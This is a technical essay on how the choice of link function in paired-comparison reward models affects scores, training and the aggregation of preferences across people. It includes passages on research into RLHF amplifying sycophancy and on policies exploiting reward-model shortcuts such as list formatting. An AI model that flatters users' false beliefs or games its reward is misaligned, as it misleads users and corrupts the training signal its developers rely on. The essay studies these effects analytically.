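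These averages have a clear meaning whichever link is true, but they depend on which opponents are in the set. Adding them across people also reintroduces a link. When every option meets every other equally often, Borda scores have the same spacing as scores fitted by least squares with the linear link. Under that link, a rise from 90% to 99% counts for less than a quarter as much as a rise from 50% to 90%. Under the logistic link, the rise from 90% to 99% counts for slightly more than the rise from 50% to 90%.

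## How fitting sets the extreme scores

Suppose A beats a reference option in all ten of their comparisons. Under the logistic, probit, Laplace or Cauchy link, no finite score predicts a 100% win rate, because these curves approach 1 without reaching it. The likelihood of the ten wins is $F(s)^{10}$, which keeps rising with A's score $s$, so the maximum likelihood estimate is infinite. The linear link reaches 1 at a score of 1, and all higher scores fit equally well. Any finite score for A therefore depends on something besides A's results.

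An option that always beats one rival can still have a finite score if it sometimes loses to another. Tsukida and Gupta (2011) write in *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data* that maximum likelihood avoids infinite scores when there are more than two options, because the other results constrain the scores, but this depends on what those results are. Suppose A beats B 10–0 and C 9–1, while B beats C 7–3. The logistic fit gives A a score of 3.26, B 0.56 and C 0, and predicts that A beats B 94% of the time. If A had also won its tenth comparison with C, its score would be infinite. In general, finite scores exist only if, however we split the options into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other.

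In reward-model data, each answer usually appears in a single comparison with a single vote, so every observed share is 0% or 100%. A flexible enough model could keep lowering its training loss by widening every score gap. In practice, the gaps stop growing because the model has limited flexibility, a penalty discourages large weights, or the developer ends training.

### Smoothing rules, priors and early stopping

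A common smoothing rule adds half a win to each side, which turns $w$ wins in $n$ comparisons into a share of $(w + 0.5)/(n + 1)$. After $n$ straight wins the odds are $2n + 1$ to 1, so the logistic score is $\ln(2n+1)$. Another remedy is a prior, an assumption about which scores are plausible before any votes come in. When little is known about the options, Tsukida and Gupta suggest a standard normal prior on each score $s$, which subtracts $s^2/2$ from the log-likelihood. If the reference option's score is fixed at zero, the logistic score after $n$ straight wins then solves $n(1 - \sigma(s)) = s$.

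| Straight wins | Half-win rule, logistic | Half-win rule, probit | Normal prior, logistic | Normal prior, probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.04 | 1.69 | 1.63 | 1.47 |
| 100 | 5.30 | 2.58 | 3.36 | 2.38 |
| 1,000 | 7.60 | 3.29 | 5.25 | 3.12 |

In every column, an option scores higher just because people compared it more often. Under the half-win rule, 1,000 straight wins give 2.5 times the logistic score of ten straight wins, and 1.9 times the probit score. If one group voted unanimously for its favourite outcome 1,000 times and another group did so ten times, adding the logistic scores would give the first group's preference 2.5 times the weight of the second's.

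More straight wins raise the lower limit on an option's true score but don't set an upper limit. At the 5% level, ten straight wins rule out true win rates below 74%, and a thousand rule out those below 99.7%. An option with a true win rate of 90% and a logistic score of 2.20 wins ten in a row about a third of the time, and one with a win rate of 99.9% and a score of 6.91 almost always does. If both win all ten, the rule gives each a score of 3.04.

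Small changes to the rule also change the score. Tsukida and Gupta describe moving half a vote from the winner to the loser, which gives a logistic score of 2.94 after ten straight wins, while moving a whole vote gives 2.20. They recommend half a vote for analysts who use such a fix, but note that no value is best in general. They reject the older practice of dropping unanimous pairs because it discards evidence that people strongly prefer one option.

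Some training methods invert the link at every step, so they need a rule of this kind built in. Zhang and Ying's 2024 method, ZPG (zeroth-order policy gradient), has a panel of evaluators compare two attempts at a task and converts the share of votes for one attempt into a score difference. To avoid infinities, it first trims the share to lie between $\Delta$ and $1-\Delta$. The suggested $\Delta$ is the probability, under the link, that the lower-scoring attempt wins a vote when the score difference is as large as possible. If scores can differ by at most 20, the logistic link gives a difference of 20 for a unanimous panel of 1,000, but only 6.9 if one evaluator dissents.

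A standard normal prior also keeps preferences closer to an even split under the logistic link than under the probit link, because a one-unit difference in score means a 73% preference on the logistic scale and 84% on the probit scale. Widening the logistic prior by the usual factor of 1.7 raises the three scores in the table to 2.40, 4.22 and 6.15.

Priors matter most when votes are few, as in the system Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake (2026) describe in *CUPID in the Model Zoo*. It helps a user pick a language model by showing pairs of answers and updating a joint normal distribution (a Gaussian process) over the models' scores. The system favours models whose scores are high or still uncertain, so it needs a good measure of uncertainty after a handful of votes. Nguyen and colleagues chose the probit link mainly because it follows from normally distributed utilities and combines cleanly with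 a Gaussian process to give well-calibrated uncertainty. They regard Bradley–Terry models as better suited to producing single best estimates.

The second reason is only partly specific to the probit. The system still needs an approximation to update its scores after a vote, and the same one works with a logistic link. But the probit then gives an exact formula for the predicted preference, $\Phi(\mu/\sqrt{2\sigma^2 + v})$, where $\mu$ and $v$ are the mean and variance of the score gap between two models and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of each model's noise. The logistic link needs an approximation for this prediction, such as the one by Crooks.

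Early stopping works differently, because the score depends on the length of training. Suppose we start at zero and use gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the score a small step in the direction that lowers the average loss. Let $t$ be the number of steps times the step size. For an option that always wins, the logistic score follows

$$s + e^s = t + 1,$$

so it is 4.6 at $t = 100$ and 6.9 at $t = 1{,}000$. The probit score reaches about 3.1 and 3.8. Training ten times as long has roughly the same effect as collecting ten times as many votes under the half-win rule.

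### Confident mistakes and mislabelled votes

The two links also react differently when a vote goes against a strong favourite. Let $m$ be the winner's score minus the loser's, so $m$ is negative when the model expected the other result. The loss is $-\ln F(m)$. For large negative $m$,

$$-\ln \sigma(m) \approx |m|, \qquad -\ln \Phi(m) \approx \frac{m^2}{2} + \ln\big(|m|\sqrt{2\pi}\big).$$

The logistic loss grows linearly with the size of the mistake, and the probit loss grows quadratically. The size of the gradient determines how strongly a vote moves the scores. For the logistic link it is $\sigma(-m)$, which never exceeds 1. For the probit link it is $\phi(m)/\Phi(m)$, which is close to $|m|$ and has no upper limit. The table shows both on the logistic scale, using the factor 1.702.

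| Losing option's lead | Logistic loss | Probit loss | Logistic gradient | Probit gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.13 | 2.12 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 5.01 | 6.41 | 0.99 | 1.90 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 1.00 | 3.55 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 72.4 | 1.00 | 6.95 |

(Two models that are equally confident in the wrong option, say at 99%, have the same loss of 4.61 whichever link they use. The difference lies in how fast confidence grows with the score.)

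One bad label can therefore do more damage to a probit fit than to a logistic one. Suppose a reward model gives an answer $b$ points for each correct fact. In 100 comparisons the answers differ by one fact, and people choose the better one 75 times. Both links fit this exactly. Suppose we then add one comparison in which the answers differ by ten facts and someone recorded the vote backwards. The logistic fit lowers $b$ from 1.10 to 0.62, and its prediction for a one-fact difference drops from 75% to 65%. The probit fit lowers $b$ from 0.67 to 0.22, and its prediction drops to 59%. The logistic fit changes less, but it is still hardly robust here. Both fits would change much less if the data also contained many correctly labelled ten-fact comparisons.

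Errors spread evenly through the data act like a penalty on large score gaps. If each label is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, and the loss for a gap $z$ is $\ell(z)$, the expected loss on a pair where the true label always favours the same option is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-z) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon\big[\ell(z) + \ell(-z)\big].$$

The term in square brackets grows like $|z|$ for the logistic loss and like $z^2/2$ for the probit loss. With 1% of labels wrong, the best-fitting gap is 4.60 under the logistic link and 2.33 under the probit, regardless of the number of votes.

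*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removes this penalty with a loss for which $\ell(z) + \ell(-z)$ is constant, such as the sigmoid loss, $\sigma(-z)$. Wrong labels then leave the best-fitting scores unchanged, provided the error rate is below one half and is the same for every pair. The paper also shows that errors in only one direction, such as wrong votes for whichever answer comes first, are equivalent to a lower rate of errors in both directions.

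The drawback is that score gaps no longer reflect how strong a preference is. For any preference above 50%, the sigmoid loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so fitting pushes the gap toward infinity whether the preference is 51% or 99%. Nishimori and colleagues prove that getting the order right is enough for training to improve on the starting chatbot. Adding up different people's scores requires meaningful sizes as well as the right order.

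### Fitting a logistic model to choices with another link

If people's choices follow a different link, a logistic fit with unlimited data gives the model's closest approximation to the true choice probabilities, as measured by average Kullback–Leibler divergence. The average weights each pair by how often people compared it. More votes therefore make the scores more precise, but the values they converge to still depend on which pairs people compared and how often.

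In the earlier chain, A beats B and B beats C 90% of the time. If the probit link is correct, A beats C 99.5% of the time. The gap between A and C in a fitted logistic model then depends on how often people compare each pair, even though their preferences stay the same. The gap is 4.39 if the data contain only the first two pairs, 4.52 if people compare all three pairs equally often, and 4.91 if they compare A with C ten times as often as each of the other pairs. It approaches 5.26 as comparisons of A with C come to dominate the data.

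This problem arises only when the comparisons form a closed loop, since otherwise the logistic fit is exact.

### Preferences that fit no link

Some preferences don't fit any model of this kind. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study why chatbots trained on human choices tend to agree with users' false beliefs. Weak training against a reward model makes a chatbot more agreeable if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. If the logistic model is right, this reward gap exactly equals the average log-odds over all comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one, so the votes can be used to predict whether training will have this effect.

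Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which the average and the gap have opposite signs. Answers a and b agree with the user, while c and d correct the user. The chatbot produces a, b, c and d with probabilities 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, which also determine how often each pair comes up.

| Pair | First answer preferred | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| a or b | 49.1% | 16% |
| a or c | 41.4% | 9% |
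| a or d | 12.6% | 3% |
| b or c | 35.6% | 47% |
| b or d | 98.0% | 16% |
| c or d | 5.6% | 9% |

The average log-odds favour the agreeing answers by 0.316, but the fitted logistic model gives them an average reward 0.066 lower than that of the correcting answers.

The positive average comes entirely from b's 98% win rate over d, which is 3.89 in log-odds. The fitted model predicts only 58% for that pair because the preferences are circular: c usually beats b, b almost always beats d, and d almost always beats c. No set of scores can reproduce a circle under any increasing, symmetric link. The fitted scores are therefore a compromise that gives the most weight to the most common pair, b against c, which the correcting answer usually wins.

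The signs still disagree under the probit link, where the average of the inverse-probit differences is about +0.12 and the fitted gap is about −0.04. Under the logistic link, the signs would agree if people compared all six pairs equally often. The same preferences would then give a fitted gap of about +0.30, with the answers in each group weighted as before.

Shapira and colleagues also prove that if all the probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, the fitted gap can fall below the average log-odds by at most the model's average error in probability on these pairs, divided by $\delta(1-\delta)$. The 98% preference makes $\delta$ 0.02, so the bound is 51 times the average error. Near-unanimous comparisons therefore make the bound very weak, even if the model fits most pairs well.

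A mere change of link can also reverse the sign of an average reward gap, without any circle. In another construction, Shapira and colleagues show that agreeing answers can win most of their comparisons and still have a lower average reward, because a few of them lose very heavily. Suppose 90% of the agreeing answers beat a correcting answer 61% of the time, and the other 10% lose to it 99% of the time. With the correcting answer at zero, the average score of the agreeing answers is

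$$0.9 \times 0.447 - 0.1 \times 4.595 = -0.06$$

under the logistic link and

$$0.9 \times 0.279 - 0.1 \times 2.326 = +0.02$$

under the probit. The links disagree only about how much the rare 99% defeats should count.

### Training with a mismatched link

Zhang and Ying have run two sets of experiments in which the simulated judges follow one link and some of the training methods assume another. The methods they compare use the link in different ways:

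- Reward model plus PPO fits a logistic reward model and then trains on it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.
- DPO, and a version called online DPO that keeps collecting new comparisons, build the logistic link into the training loss.
- ZPG makes a small random change to the program's parameters, estimates the change in score by inverting the link, and takes a larger step when the estimated change is larger.

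The 2024 experiments use a five-by-five grid with random rewards on about half of the squares. In each attempt, a program makes 20 moves, each with a 40% chance of going in the opposite direction. Between updates, 1,000 simulated evaluators judge each of 1,000 pairs of attempts. They follow the logistic link in one version of the experiments and, in the other, what Zhang and Ying call a Weibull link, $2^{-2^{-d}}$, which is the recentred Gumbel curve in a different unit. ZPG uses the correct link in both versions, while the other methods always use the logistic one.

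| Method | Return, logistic judges | Return, Gumbel-curve judges |
|---|---|---|
| ZPG | 1.94 | 2.13 |
| Reward model plus PPO | 1.80 | 1.72 |
| Online DPO | 1.71 | 1.69 |
| DPO | −4.13 | −4.25 |

Each figure has a reported margin of 0.09. The mismatched methods lost between 0.02 and 0.12, while ZPG changed by 0.19 even though it had the right link both times. Zhang and Ying conclude that the mismatch did not significantly harm the other methods. DPO did almost as badly with logistic judges, so its poor result has other causes.

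The later experiments found larger effects. *Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) introduces a method that needs no link. Like ZPG, it makes a random change to the parameters, but it then moves towards whichever version most judges prefer, using only that majority preference. The main tests use two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. All the methods start from a program trained to imitate an expert, and most then make 1,000 updates, each using one pair of attempts and 101 judges. The judges follow either the logistic or the linear link, while ZPG, online DPO and the reward model always assume the logistic. The table also includes an evolution strategy that uses no link and keeps whichever version the judges prefer.

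| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic judges | HalfCheetah, linear judges | Hopper, logistic judges | Hopper, linear judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Reward model plus PPO | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |
| Evolution strategy | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |

With the correct link, ZPG did slightly better than Sign-SZPO. With linear judges, ZPG's average return fell by 388 on HalfCheetah and 248 on Hopper, while Sign-SZPO's fell by less than 50 on each.

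A plausible explanation for ZPG's losses is that the two curves treat strong preferences differently. On HalfCheetah, linear judges prefer the better attempt 55% of the time when the difference in return is 100. ZPG, assuming logistic judges with the settings from the matched test, would estimate that difference as 67. When the true difference is 980, the judges prefer the better attempt 99% of the time, and ZPG would estimate 1,532. ZPG still moves in the right direction, but its steps are too small when the judges are divided and too large when they nearly agree. Zhang and Ying describe the effect as a learning rate that varies out of control.

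But the mismatch may not account for the whole drop. The evolution strategy has no link function, yet it lost 415 on Hopper. The linear judges were also worse at telling close attempts apart. When two attempts had nearly equal returns, their choice probabilities changed with the difference in return only two-thirds as fast as the logistic judges' on HalfCheetah, and four-fifths as fast on Hopper. In an additional grid experiment in the same paper, the logistic judges were 12.5 times as sensitive as the linear ones, so the severe losses of DPO and PPO there are even harder to attribute to the shape of the link. Giving both kinds of judge the same sensitivity when returns are nearly equal would better isolate the effect of the link's shape.

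Neither paper tests the probit link, which is closer to the logistic than the linear link or the Gumbel curve is.

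## When sums and concave transforms change the winner

Two links that fit the same choices equally well can pick different winners for a group. Suppose each person compares every outcome with the same reference option, and $p_k(x)$ is the share of comparisons in which person $k$ chooses outcome $x$. The logistic score is then $s_k(x) = \sigma^{-1}(p_k(x))$, and the probit score is $h(s_k(x))$, where $h$ is the conversion function. An analyst who applies a transform $\varphi$ to the probit scores and adds the results computes

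$$W(x) = \sum_k \varphi\big(h(s_k(x))\big).$$

Applying the transform $\varphi(h(s))$ to the logistic scores gives the same total, so changing the link has the same effect as making an equivalent change to the rule. Even the plain sum of probit scores is a sum of transformed logistic scores.

A rule is averse to inequality if, for a given total, it prefers scores that are closer together. The curvature of the combined transform shows how the link affects this:

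$$\frac{d^2}{ds^2}\,\varphi(h(s)) = \varphi''(h(s))\,h'(s)^2 + \varphi'(h(s))\,h''(s).$$

The first term comes from the chosen rule. The second has the same sign as $h''$, which is negative above the reference option and positive below it. Switching from logit to probit therefore increases aversion to inequality above the reference and reduces it below. Below the reference, a plain sum of probit scores favours concentrating a given logistic loss on one person.

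Neither link is neutral. If we start from probit scores instead, the logistic link bends the scale in the opposite direction.

### A tie that the probit link breaks

In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) compare two example chatbot responses on two criteria, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. The balanced response beats a reference response 90% of the time on both criteria. The lopsided one beats it 45% of the time on one criterion and 99% on the other. Each response's logistic scores sum to 4.394. The tie is exact because adding log-odds is equivalent to multiplying odds, and $9 \times 9 = (45/55) \times 99 = 81$.

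Other links break the tie. The last column below shows how high the 99% would have to be for the two responses to tie.

| Link | Balanced (90%, 90%) | Lopsided (45%, 99%) | Share needed for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.600 | 0.880 | Impossible |
| Probit | 2.563 | 2.201 | 99.64% |
| Logistic | 4.394 | 4.394 | 99% |
| Laplace | 3.219 | 3.807 | 98.2% |
| Cauchy | 6.155 | 31.66 | 95% |

If the 99% rises to 99.2%, the logistic and probit links give different winners. The lopsided response wins by 4.620 to 4.394 under the logistic link and loses by 2.283 to 2.563 under the probit. No scale factor can remove the disagreement, which lasts until the share reaches 99.64%. In 1,000 comparisons, that range includes any count from 9 defeats down to 4.

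The recentred Gumbel curve does worse because the winner depends on the order in which the data file lists the responses. In the original example, the lopsided response wins by 4.09 to 3.77 if the reference is listed second, but the balanced response wins by 2.40 to 1.75 if the reference is listed first.

Suppose the two criteria are two people and the responses are two policies, each compared with the status quo. Both people choose the balanced policy 90% of the time. Person 1 chooses the lopsided policy 45% of the time, and person 2 chooses it 99.2% of the time. On the logistic scale, moving from the balanced policy to the lopsided one lowers person 1's score by 2.40 and raises person 2's by 2.62. On the probit scale, the loss is 1.41 and the gain is 1.13. Person 2's last few percentage points therefore make up for person 1's loss of half their support on the logistic scale, but not on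 the probit scale.

The direction of the effect also depends on the reference. Suppose both people's choices follow the logistic link exactly, and a new survey uses a much better reference option, 5 logits above the status quo for each of them. The balanced policy now wins 5.7% of the time with each person. The lopsided one wins 0.5% of the time with person 1 and 45.5% with person 2. Both logistic totals fall by 10, so the lopsided policy keeps its lead of 0.23. But the probit totals are now −3.16 for the balanced policy and −2.66 for the lopsided one, so the probit link switches sides. Nobody's preferences have changed. (If the choices followed the probit link instead, the probit verdict would be the stable one.)

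### The unit and the tail in an exponential rule

Some rules are also sensitive to the unit of the scores. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) combines different people's reward scores with a family of exponential rules. One member of the family uses

$$\varphi(s) = -e^{-s},$$

so it picks the outcome with the smallest total loss $\sum_k e^{-s_k}$. Adding the same constant to everyone's scores multiplies every loss by the same number and changes no decision. Multiplying everyone's scores by a constant does matter, because it makes the rule more or less averse to inequality.

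Suppose two groups compare outcomes A and B with a popular status quo. The first group chooses A over the status quo 1% of the time, and the second does so 50% of the time. Both groups choose B over the status quo 2.5% of the time.

| Scores used | Loss from A | Loss from B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 100 | 78 | B |
| Probit | 11.2 | 14.2 | A |
| Probit × 1.596 | 42.0 | 45.7 | A |
| Probit × 1.702 | 53.4 | 56.2 | A |
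| Probit × 1.814 | 69.0 | 70.0 | A |
| Probit × 1.869 | 78.3 | 78.0 | B |

The difference between the first two rows is little evidence about the shape of the links, because a change of unit alone can produce it. If we keep the logistic link and divide all the scores by 1.702, the losses become 15.9 for A and 17.2 for B, so A wins there too.

The rescaled rows show the effect of the tail alone, because the factor 1.702 makes the two scales agree closely for moderate preferences. A still wins. The first group's loss from A falls 47%, from 99 under the logistic link to 52 under the rescaled probit link, while each group's loss from B falls 28%, from 39 to 28. The 1% share lies farther out in the tail than the 2.5% share, so the probit link shrinks its score by more, and the exponential magnifies the difference.

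B wins again once the factor exceeds about 1.86, so the choice of factor also decides the winner here. For example, B wins with a factor of 1.869, which makes the score exact for a 2.5% share but less accurate for moderate shares.

Under the logistic link, $e^{-s}$ is simply $(1-p)/p$, the odds against the outcome. The rule is then an Atkinson transform of the odds. Atkinson transforms, named after the economist Anthony Atkinson, have the form

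$$\varphi(v) = \frac{v^{1-\varepsilon}}{1-\varepsilon}, \qquad v > 0,$$

where a larger $\varepsilon$ means more aversion to inequality and the logarithm takes over at $\varepsilon = 1$. The exponential rule above corresponds to $\varepsilon = 2$ with $v = p/(1-p)$. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) uses the same equivalence for a measure of people's power: an exponential rule on the logarithm of a quantity is an Atkinson rule on the quantity itself. Under the probit link, the exponential of a score is no longer the odds, so this reading is lost.

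### Logarithms and the choice of zero

Atkinson transforms of the scores themselves have the opposite weakness. Multiplying all scores by a constant doesn't change the ranking, but the scores must be positive. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines the equivalent family of power means only for positive utilities. If someone prefers the reference option to another option, their score for the other option is negative, so an analyst must add a constant to all scores before taking logarithms.

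Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, add a constant $C_0$ large enough to make every score positive. The constant cancels from every comparison, but they note that different constants can lead to different welfare-maximizing policies. Their guarantees hold only for the constant chosen in advance.

The constant and the link interact. Ranking outcomes A and B from the last example by the sum of the logarithms of their shifted scores gives the same order as ranking them by the product of those scores.

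| Scores used | Constant added | Product for A | Product for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 4.7 | 0.49 | 1.07 | B |
| Probit × 1.702 | 4.7 | 3.48 | 1.86 | A |
| Logistic | 5.0 | 2.02 | 1.79 | A |

With a constant of 4.7, the first group's logistic score for A is barely above zero, so the product is tiny. The rescaled probit score is still well above zero with the same constant. Raising the constant to 5 removes the disagreement, but the choices don't determine which constant is right.

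If everyone prefers every outcome to the reference, we can leave the zero where it is. Ranking by the product of the scores is then the Nash welfare rule. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (Shilov, Nax and Bolognani, 2026) applies this rule to each person's gain over a baseline and stresses that each person's own unit cancels. This is an advantage for preference scores because if one group's choices are twice as noisy, all its scores halve and so does every product, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

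The shape of the link can still change the winner. Suppose two people choose outcome X over the reference 99% and 70% of the time, and both choose Y over it 87% of the time. If we multiply the two people's utilities, the logistic link gives 3.89 for X and 3.61 for Y, so X wins. The probit link gives 1.22 for X and 1.27 for Y, so Y wins. Rescaling the utilities doesn't change either ranking.

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) use two formulas to avoid logarithms of negative numbers in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*. In the version they selected, a score $r$ becomes $\ln(r - \tau + 1)$ above a threshold $\tau$ and $\beta(r - \tau)$ below it, where $\beta$ sets the penalty for bad answers. They trained Gemma 2B, a small language model, on the sum of a helpfulness score and a transformed harmlessness score, with $\tau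 = 0$ and $\beta = 2$. A larger model acting as judge preferred the resulting model's answers to those of a model trained on the plain sum in 75% of untied comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness.

The harsher penalty seems to have mattered more than the logarithm. Setting $\beta$ back to 1 severely reduced helpfulness, while removing the logarithm changed the results only slightly. The formula depends on both the zero and the unit of the score scale, since the "+1" is one unit of score. The settings came from a search over a few values on validation data, so they suit one pair of reward models. Refitting those models with the probit link would mean repeating the search.

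Estimating the link from data does not supply the missing unit or zero either. Kallus's learners leave both undetermined, but an exponential rule requires the unit and a logarithmic rule requires the zero.

### When no link can reverse the order

If everyone chooses X over the reference at least as often as they choose Y over it, no increasing link can put Y ahead under a sum or any increasing transform. If the rule treats people alike, this result also holds when some people choose Y over the reference more often than X, as long as X's share is at least as high as Y's at every rank once each outcome's shares are sorted from lowest to highest.

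A plain sum with a symmetric link allows a weaker condition, because a 90% share and a 10% share cancel exactly. For each level $t$ between 50% and 100%, let

$$N(t) = \#\{k : p_k > t\} - \#\{k : p_k < 1 - t\}.$$

This is the number of people who choose the outcome more than $t$ of the time, minus the number who choose the reference more than $t$ of the time. The sum of the scores is

$$\sum_k F^{-1}(p_k) = \int_{1/2}^{1} N(t)\, dF^{-1}(t).$$

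The link affects only how much of the score scale lies at each level $t$. If X's $N(t)$ is at least as large as Y's at every level, X's total score is at least as high as Y's under every symmetric link. For example, under any such link, the scores for shares of 80% and 20% add up to zero, while the scores for 95% and 4% add up to less than zero, even though 95% is the highest of the four shares.

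If $N(t)$ favours X at some levels and Y at others, X will win under some symmetric link and Y under another. In the earlier example, the balanced policy leads at every level up to 90%, and the lopsided one leads from 90% to 99.2%. Under the logistic link, 90% and 99.2% are 2.62 units of score apart, just enough to outweigh the balanced policy's lead of 2.40 below 90%, so the lopsided policy wins. Under the probit link, they are 1.13 units apart and the balanced policy's lead is 1.41, so the balanced policy wins.

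For the logistic and probit links, suppose all the scores are above the reference. If X's lowest logistic score, the sum of its two lowest, and so on up to its full total are each at least as high as the other outcome's, then X's total is also at least as high after any increasing concave transform of the scores, including $h$. With two people, these two links can therefore disagree only if the outcome with the higher logistic total has the lower minimum score.

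Moderate shares leave little room for any disagreement. If every share lies between 25% and 75%, probit scores multiplied by 1.62 are within 0.006 of the logistic scores. The plain sums can then favor different outcomes only if the two outcomes' average logistic scores differ by less than 0.012. Near an even split, that is about 0.3 percentage points, far less than the sampling error in most surveys.

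These conditions assume that the data contain only direct comparisons with the reference. When the data also include other pairs, the two links can fit different probabilities to the same comparison, so the conditions must hold for both sets of fitted probabilities.

One experiment suggests that even large changes to the rule for combining scores may make no visible difference. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) asked small groups in the UK to write their opinions on political questions. A language model used these opinions to draft 16 possible consensus statements, and a reward model trained on pairwise preferences predicted each member's score for each draft. They assumed that scores were comparable between people and selected the draft with the highest sum, product or minimum of the members' scores.

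When participants rated the selected statements, no rule did reliably better than the others on the measure it was meant to maximise. In the only comparison that differed clearly from chance, statements chosen by the sum did better for the least satisfied member than those chosen by the minimum, the opposite of what the minimum rule is meant to achieve. Bakker and colleagues suggest that the sum already raised the lowest ratings, so the rules tended towards similar results. Changing the link in that system would probably have had no detectable effect either. The result may not apply to choices between policies that help different people, since all the drafts came from one model trained to find agreement.

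### Adding log probabilities

Wang and colleagues propose a transform that starts from probabilities. They call a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ "good" if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response. The aim is to train a chatbot that makes good responses more likely:

$$\pi_{\text{target}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, P(\text{good} \mid x, y)^{1/\gamma},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting chatbot and $\gamma$ limits how far training may move it. Standard training on a reward $u$ multiplies $\pi_0$ by $e^{u/\gamma}$, as in the earlier formula for the best new chatbot, so it reaches this target if $u = \ln P(\text{good} \mid x, y)$. With a logistic reward model $r$, this becomes

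$$u(x,y) = \ln \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big),$$

where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of the reference response. Wang and colleagues call it the log-sigmoid-centred transform. Far below the reference it is nearly a straight line, and above the reference it soon flattens out.

When there are several criteria, Wang and colleagues add the transformed scores. If judgements on the criteria are independent for a given prompt and response, the sum is the log of the probability that the response is good on all of them. In the original tied example, this probability is 0.81 for the balanced response and 0.45 for the lopsided one, so training with $\gamma = 1$ multiplies the odds of the balanced response against the lopsided one by 1.8. If we again treat the criteria as people who choose independently, the outcome with the highest sum is the one most likely to win a unanimous vote against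 the reference. This application to people is ours, since Wang and colleagues contrast their aim of meeting every criterion with the problem of combining the preferences of people who disagree.

The experiments used Anthropic's public preference data, with about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and about 42,000 for harmlessness. Half of each set was used to train a small reward model, and the other half to train a version of Google's PaLM 2 with PPO. For harmlessness, the reference was a refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, it was the 85th percentile of the starting model's answers to the same prompt, estimated from 64 samples. Two models not used in training evaluated the results.

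On each criterion separately, training on the transformed score gave higher win rates than training on the raw score at every level of drift, according to both judges. The model trained on the transformed score produced fewer very low and very high scores. It also relied less on formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional, two shortcuts that the reward models scored too highly.

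To test the combined rule, Wang and colleagues compared the transformed sum with a weighted sum of raw scores, using the best of nine weights. They counted a response as a win only if it beat the starting model's median on both criteria. The transformed sum did better, both in PPO training and when used only to select the best of up to 191 sampled answers. It was ahead even at low drift, where the chatbot has had little chance to exploit errors in the reward model, so the gain there probably came from the more balanced trade-off. The gap was much larger at high drift. Both parts of the transform were necessary. Centring the scores without the log-sigmoid made no difference, and applying the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of zero gave worse results than the raw scores.

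The benefit was more limited when Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested the same transform on Gemma2-2B with a different data set in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. The reward kept rising while the win rate against the starting model fell. After one pass through the data, the win rate, adjusted for answer length, was 47.6%, compared with 0.1% for raw scores. Their own method, which uses the probability $p$ as the reward instead of $\ln p$, reached 70.8%. Both rewards level off for very good answers, but for very bad ones $p$ levels off near 0 while $\ln p$ keeps falling without limit.

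### What the transform does to the choice of link

The log-sigmoid formula is specific to the logistic link, but the idea behind it is not. For any link $F$ and a score $s = F^{-1}(p)$ measured from the reference,

$$\ln F(s) = \ln F\big(F^{-1}(p)\big) = \ln p.$$

If people compare the outcome directly with the reference, we can estimate $p$ from their choices alone, so the link function doesn't affect $\ln p$. A 90% share gives $\ln 0.9 = -0.105$ whether we calculate it as $\ln\sigma(2.197)$ or $\ln\Phi(1.282)$.

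Wang and colleagues argue for flattening the top of the scale. If one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%, training on raw logistic scores with $\gamma = 1$ multiplies the second response's chances relative to the first by about 10. Raw probit scores would multiply them by 2.1, or by 3.7 if the scores were first scaled by 1.702. Training on log win probabilities multiplies them by 1.01 under every link.

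Summing a function of the scores is guaranteed to give the same winner under different links only if the function changes along with the link. Suppose two people choose X over the reference 1% and 90% of the time, and both choose Y over it 10% of the time. The products of the probabilities are 0.009 for X and 0.010 for Y, so Y wins. An analyst who fits probit scores, multiplies them by 1.702 and then applies the logistic formula $\ln\sigma$ gets products of 0.017 for X and 0.010 for Y, so X wins. Any fixed function of the score can change the winner in this way, including the exponential, the square root and the two-part formula of Maura-Rivero and colleagues.

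The choice of link also matters when $p$ is a prediction. In the earlier chain of two 90% preferences, the weaker option's predicted share was 1.2% under the logistic link and 0.5% under the probit. Changing the link from logistic to probit moves the weaker option's log probability substantially, from −4.41 to −5.26, but barely changes the stronger option's, from −0.012 to −0.005. In the experiments above, people did not compare most of the responses with the reference. A logistic reward model supplied the probabilities, so the results still depended on its link.

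A related approach asks people for probabilities in the first place. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* has each person divide 100% among the possible answers and then pools the reports. One family of pooling rules gives answer $a$ a weight proportional to

$$\Big(\sum_i P_i(a)^\alpha\Big)^{1/\alpha},$$

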